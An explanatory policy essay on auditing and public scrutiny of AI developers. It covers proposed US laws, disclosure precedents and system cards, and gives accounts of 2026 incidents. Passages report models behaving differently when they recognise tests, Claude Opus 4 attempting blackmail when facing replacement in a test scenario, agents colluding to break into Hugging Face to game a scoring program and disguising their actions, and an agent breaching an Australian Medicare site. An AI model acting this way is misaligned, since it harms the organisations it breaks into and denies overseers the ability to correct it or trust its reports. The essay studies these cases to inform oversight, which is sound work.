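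Auditing an AI model differs from auditing a company's accounts because the model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Volkswagen built this behaviour into about 11 million diesel cars, using software that cut exhaust fumes only when it detected a laboratory test. AI models can tell tests from real use without being programmed to do so. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish test conversations from real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. This doesn't show that the model behaved worse when it thought nobody was testing it, but an auditor can't simply assume that it behaved the same.

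Researchers exposed Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests by measuring its cars' emissions on the road. AI auditors could likewise study records of a model's ordinary work, but this would require much more access than a standard test does.

### Evaluators who stay inside the company

A yearly audit also comes too late to catch a dangerous training run while it is happening. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI began doing so in November.

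An embedded evaluator might have noticed before the July break-in that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. The evaluator could also see a model before its developer trains it to refuse dangerous requests, and talk to staff who are worried about the model. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly stations its own inspectors at every American nuclear plant, although those at Davis-Besse missed the acid that was eating through the reactor lid.

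Unlike the nuclear inspectors, who work for an agency that can shut the plant, the AI evaluators are there at the company's invitation, and no law requires the company to keep them or act on what they find. The outside auditors in the White House Accord have the same weakness. Embedded evaluators could therefore better inform developers and the public without making a careless developer stop. They may also come to depend on the company for access and the interesting work it brings, even if someone else pays their salaries.

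### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft federal law. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, which relays Politico's account, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators directly, but the payment could not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have to ensure that the department was notified within 72 hours.

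To stop the model, the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., and show a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could halt a model on its own. The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, so Illinois could lose its audits before the first one took place.

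Anthropic calls these "sensible policies", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. The draft would require testing and independent evaluation and would let the government block dangerous models, a power that no American state law in the table includes. A judge would protect developers from an official who acted on weak evidence or for political reasons. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* reports that government export restrictions cut off access to two of Anthropic's models from 12 June 2026 until the end of the month. Anthropic therefore has its own interest in limiting who can impose such restrictions.

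Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the rival House bill, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The News International describes 50 casualties and $1 billion as high thresholds. Measured by the expected penalty, they are rather low, because a developer worth $800 billion could pay $1 billion in damages without much trouble. The word "imminent" may be the greater obstacle, because a judge could reasonably decide that Ball's $5 trillion attack isn't imminent if it has only a 1% chance of happening this year.

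The draft also puts the burden of proof on the government. Frances Kelsey could hardly have kept thalidomide off the American market under such a rule, because she didn't yet know about the birth defects.

### The FRONTIER Act

The House bill began as a 269-page discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published in June 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes audits every six months by licensed auditors with full access to records, staff and systems. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. At that rate, a year-long violation would cost $365 million, and the developer in the earlier example would lose its $20 million saving in under three weeks. A federal licence would also give the government power over the auditors, much as it has over financial auditors.

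The draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, and this provision caused most of the opposition. Trade unions and consumer advocates rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July 2025, the Senate had already voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill.

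The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. The one on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act, reached the House on 23 July. It would require safety plans, incident reports and independent audits, with duties that depend on a developer's size. The News International reports that it would also let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes the sponsors' reasons, mainly that one national standard would replace differing state rules and give smaller developers lighter duties. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, called the bill a "positive step" in the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026).

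### Small developers and foreign ones

Critics of these laws say compliance takes money from useful work and helps the largest companies. An audit that cost $5 million would take 1% of revenue from a developer with $500 million in revenue, but only 0.01% from one with $50 billion. Revenue thresholds spare the smallest companies this cost, but they also exempt any small company with a dangerous model. A rule based on what a model can do would miss fewer such companies, but somebody would have to test every model that might qualify.

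The other common objection is that American rules will help China. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) raised it against a stricter Senate bill, which would require developers to get the Energy Department's approval before deployment or face fines of $1 million a day. Dean Ball called that bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". Delay does real harm, as it did with drugs, and a long queue for approval could hold back American developers while foreign ones released their models. The objection is much weaker against a yearly audit, which doesn't delay releases. New York's law also applies to foreign developers whose models operate in the state, although its attorney general might struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American office.

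### After the November elections

Neither federal proposal had become law by December 2026. Obernolte told Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that he hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined package in December. The November elections then gave Democrats a majority in both chambers from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes.

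Her version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, so states could keep stricter rules. It would also require more incident reports, as well as disclosures and audits when a company uses AI to build new AI with little human involvement. This would extend outside checks to work that can go wrong long before a release. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before the new members take their seats in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

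President Trump, who has dismissed calls to slow AI down as "negative forces", could still veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. The Democrats have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so if every member voted, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to join them.

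## Public scrutiny of high-stakes science and business

Even without a new federal law, outsiders can learn a lot about an AI developer from its published test results, its employees, journalists and official inquiries. Two different arguments support giving outsiders this information.

Public scrutiny matters in practice because customers, courts and regulators can punish only what they know about. Information raises q, the chance that a company has to answer for a harm, and sometimes also increases the business it loses. DuPont kept q low by withholding its evidence on C8. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that secrecy at AI developers makes it hard to check their safety claims or to establish who is liable when something goes wrong. They think good records would also protect careful companies, because American courts consider whether precautions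 were reasonable, not just whether they were usual. In a 1932 case, a tugboat without a working radio fell short of this standard, although most tugs had none.

The other argument for public scrutiny is that people who may die for somebody else's project have a claim to a say in it, even if its owner spends the ideal amount on safety. At the chemical plant in the first section, that spending still leaves a 0.5% yearly chance of an explosion. The townspeople bear that danger, while the owner and the customers get most of the benefit.

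Residents should have a say in decisions about a plant, but not a veto, because if any one resident could forbid a plant or a busy road, no town would have either. To have a say, residents need to hear about the risk before the decision is made, and someone who answers to them must be able to change it. The secret grades that INPO gives nuclear plants satisfy the practical argument for scrutiny fairly well, because chief executives and insurers act on them, but they give the plants' neighbours no say.

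### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

Health inspectors in Los Angeles County had scored restaurants for years, but diners did not see the results. In November 1997 a television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens three evenings in a row. A month later the county voted to have restaurants display a grade in the window, and the rule took effect in January 1998.

In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie compared inspection scores and tax records for 13,544 restaurants before and after the cards were introduced. Some cities made the cards compulsory later than others, which helped separate the cards' effect from other changes. Jin and Leslie also compared hospital admissions for food poisoning in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California, and with admissions for other digestive illnesses.

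| Outcome | Original finding | After a re-analysis in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection scores | Rose by about 5% | Not re-examined |
| Restaurant revenue | 5% higher with an A than with a B, whereas scores had made no difference before | Not re-examined |
| Hospital admissions for food poisoning | Fell by 20% | In serious doubt |

Inspection scores can rise because kitchens are cleaner or because inspectors grade more leniently once a bad grade costs the owner money. Jin and Leslie used hospital figures showing a fall in illness to argue that the kitchens really were cleaner.

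Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital records from five years to 26. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before grading began, so illness would have fallen anyway as the outbreak faded. The original method also showed almost the same fall in other southern counties, which had not changed their grading.

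In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended the finding of a decline relative to central and northern California but reported that it was insignificant relative to the rest of the south. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might also have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties. In *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) question whether one county's rule could have cut illness by 20% across the whole region at once, and the outbreak seems the more likely explanation.

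The revenue figures still suggest that diners respond to a grade on the door. Grades also seem to reduce illness. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) reports that after the city introduced grades, salmonella infections fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state. But grading had spread widely before there was good evidence for it. Nearly 30 jurisdictions adopted it after the Los Angeles study, and people cited the 20% figure in 61% of the debates that Ho and colleagues identified.

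Grades can also encourage the wrong behaviour. One study that Ho and colleagues cite found that report cards on heart surgery left society worse off because of the way hospitals selected patients. In a 2005 article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Leslie himself warned that health plans might chase the best grade even if it measured the wrong things. If outsiders graded AI developers on a few well-known tests, the developers would face the same temptation.

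### What factories reported about their pollution

Restaurant grades protect customers, so the Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986, is a better guide to how disclosure affects harm to third parties. It let anyone look up a factory's emissions of each listed chemical but set no limits on them. The economist James Hamilton found that on the day the first figures came out in June 1989, companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the 40 companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

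Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by about 45% from 1988 to 1999, but part of that decline did not reflect lower actual releases. In 1990 the National Wildlife Federation examined some of the largest early reductions and found that many came from new ways of counting. Reporting thresholds can also exaggerate reductions, because factories have to report a chemical only if they use more than a certain amount of it. If the threshold is 10,000 pounds and a factory cuts its use from 10,100 to 9,900, its reported emissions drop to zero. Lori Bennear estimated that such thresholds could explain up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts.

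In 2006, Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with readings from government air monitors. For some chemicals, factories had reported large cuts that the monitors did not confirm. The studies of Responsible Care relied on the same reports, so the same doubts apply to them.

The inventory probably reduced pollution, though nobody knows by how much. It could not help with a danger that was not on the list. C8 was not listed until 2020, so a neighbour of DuPont's plant who had read every earlier entry would have found nothing about it.

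### Near misses, employees and reporters

Some of the most useful information concerns accidents that almost happened. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood its instructions for landing near Washington and narrowly missed a hill. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the hill, killing all 92 people on board.

The United States set up a confidential reporting system for aviation in 1976. NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the regulator that could suspend their licences. NASA removes the names, and the regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. This sacrifices some deterrence to get warnings of hazards before they cause deaths.

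Confidential reporting relies on people willing to admit a mistake. But if a company wants to hide something, the information has to come from an employee or a reporter. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies from 1996 to 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them, the media 13%, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%. Among employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or lost responsibilities.

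Rewards seem to offset some of what discourages employees from exposing fraud. An American who exposes fraud against the government can receive up to 30% of the money it recovers. These rewards matter most in health care, where employees exposed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

Whistleblower laws may not protect AI employees who warn about a dangerous model, because most of these laws cover reports of illegal conduct, and building such a model may break no law. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this point in an open letter in June 2024. A month earlier, the news site Vox had revealed that departing OpenAI staff risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the condition.

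California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if the developer has broken no other law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. Employees in other roles have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct. In the EU, the whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

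SB 53 offers no reward to employees who report violations. A 20% share of its largest fine would be $200,000, less than many AI engineers earn in a year.

### Asilomar and the people who were not there

Scientists have sometimes invited scrutiny before anyone forced them to. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, and some worried that this might create a new disease. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments, and as far as anyone knows, all of them did.

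About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that increased with the estimated risk. For many experiments they required weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, and they kept a few experiments off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned the plan into guidelines in 1976, and scientists who ignored them could lose their grants.

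The organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA invited a few lawyers and more than a dozen journalists, but nobody to represent laboratory technicians, environmental groups or people living near the laboratories. They also left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda. Senator Edward Kennedy called the effort commendable but inadequate, because scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause on research. Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argued in 2015 that by treating the issue as laboratory safety, the scientists had decided which questions mattered before anyone else could contribute.

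Experience supported the scientists' technical judgment. The feared epidemics never came, and the NIH began to relax its rules in 1978. But Kennedy's complaint would stand even if the scientists had estimated every risk correctly.

When Harvard planned a laboratory for riskier experiments in 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked for a halt and appointed a board of residents to study the question. The board spent months hearing scientists on both sides, then recommended letting the work go ahead with some precautions beyond those of the NIH. The council made these extra precautions law in 1977. The case is a counterexample to the fear, common among critics of public involvement, that frightened amateurs will ban whatever they don't understand.

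### The dispute over H5N1 influenza

Some research is dangerous partly because of what others could learn from it. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each reported altering H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. They wanted to know whether the virus could cause a pandemic. Critics feared a laboratory accident or an attack by someone using the published methods.

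In December 2011 a board of experts that advises the US government asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave the methods out of two bird flu papers, one from Ron Fouchier's group and one from Yoshihiro Kawaoka's. In January influenza researchers voluntarily paused the work for a planned 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. A World Health Organization meeting in February favoured full publication, partly because there was no practical way to send the details only to scientists who needed them. In March the US board reviewed revised versions and reversed its advice, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before he submitted his. Both papers appeared in 2012.

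Reviewing research at publication comes too late, because the virus already exists and several people know how to make it. American policy therefore turned to review at the funding stage.

| Date | What the US government did |
|---|---|
| March 2012 | Told its agencies to review the risky research they paid for |
| October 2014 | Stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous |
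| December 2017 | Lifted the pause and had a panel review such projects before funding them |
| May 2024 | Announced a broader policy, to start in May 2025 |
| May 2025 | Halted funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a microbe more harmful or infectious, and ordered a replacement for the 2024 policy within 120 days |

The deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement. Most of these rules depend on federal money, so a privately funded laboratory could escape them. The 2025 order also called for a plan to deal with such laboratories.

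The danger of publishing methods is a good reason to keep them secret, but not to hide the whole project. A laboratory's neighbours need to know that it works with a dangerous virus, what an accident could do and who inspects it, even if they don't need to know its methods. The panel set up in 2017 met in private, and the public learned in 2019 from a reporter at *Science* that the government had approved resuming the H5N1 experiments.

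### What AI developers publish

A system card is an AI developer's published safety report on a model. It usually describes the dangerous abilities the developer tested for, the results, any misbehaviour testers saw and the safeguards in place at release. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 described a fictional scenario in which the model faced replacement and had evidence of an engineer's affair. The model attempted blackmail in 84% of the test runs. A customer who used the model to write code would probably never have seen this behaviour.

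But the developer chooses the tests, and outsiders often can't repeat them. It could also choose when to publish. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but did not publish the model's safety report until weeks later. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model.

Hardly any customers read system cards, some of which run to more than a hundred pages. Few people read the pollution inventory either, but reporters, investors and campaigners read it for them and could compare one factory's emissions with another's. System cards are harder to compare because AI developers use different tests and change them from one model to the next.

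System cards also cover only the models that a developer releases. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the model that led the break-in was an internal research prototype. Reading OpenAI's system cards would therefore have given the public no warning of it.

### Three investigators at OpenAI

OpenAI's 37-page account of the break-in, published on 26 August 2026, shows that the company was initially unaware of its role. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

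METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, published a joint report on the same day. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had already disclosed that the agents were exchanging messages, but the researchers measured the scale. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated sent one another over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.

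According to the researchers, the agents' written reasoning indicated that they attacked mainly to find out how the scoring program worked, so that they could get it to accept answers they had obtained by cheating. The usual explanation was that the agents were after the answers to a test, but they could already produce those answers. In about 7% of the records the researchers evaluated, an agent had disguised some of its actions, though only on a small scale, so auditors can't take such records at face value.

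METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates the investigation could cover and could remove any non-public information from the report. To protect trade secrets, OpenAI allowed only 30 word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while a private version had over 100. The published report marks where something important is missing. This is a reasonable answer to the trade-secret objection, because readers know about the gaps and have an outsider's opinion on whether they matter.

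The limits on scope were more serious. METR and Redwood did not examine earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies, and they did not see OpenAI's report before it was published. OpenAI says it brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, but it chose those advisers too. Forlini points out that OpenAI's report also omits the instructions its researchers gave the agents.

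METR's researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again. They admit that this influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. American air-crash investigators are in a stronger position because they can demand evidence without an invitation.

### The Australian hearing

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It read some non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, nearly 12 weeks after the break-in, the company emailed a government inbox meant for tips from the public, where nobody noticed the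 message until the next day. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September.

A parliamentary committee on AI was formed on 20 August, according to *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026). On 6 October it questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Sam Altman declined to appear.

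Kwon apologised. He agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. He said that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that they could decide for themselves whether to notify anyone, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. So q for the Medicare breach depended largely on whether OpenAI chose to send an email.

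The public attention seems to have changed OpenAI's conduct. Kwon said the company had waited because it wanted more facts, and that it would now notify people even when it had only some of them. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports his claim that OpenAI had alerted New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. A government could contradict that claim, unlike most of what developers say about themselves.

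The documents came out in November because a senator asked for them, and they embarrassed the government too. One official had planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government has also withheld the full report of its own review, apparently for national security reasons. It released the 18 recommendations and accepted them all. One suggestion is to make it a crime for developers not to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised compulsory incident reporting, but the recommendation is only to "consider" it, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

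### Vivid risks and large ones

The Medicare breach dominated the Australian news, although Albanese called its direct effects minor. Public attention often depends more on how vivid a risk is than on how large it is. In 1987 about 75 managers and experts at the US Environmental Protection Agency ranked 31 environmental problems by the harm they did, and found that the agency's priorities matched public worries better than their own estimates of harm. Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and causes lung cancer, received little attention compared with chemical waste dumps.

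The objection is strong against letting headlines set a regulator's priorities, but weaker against giving people a say, because they can be asked in other ways. In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll reported by WPXI, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. A regulator can learn from a poll like this that people are worried, but not which precautions to require. The Cambridge board could advise on specific precautions because its members had spent months on the evidence before they answered.

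A vivid incident can also lead to regulation of less visible dangers. Albanese's planned regulator would oversee AI systems throughout their development, carry out independent evaluations and impose large penalties. His government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027.
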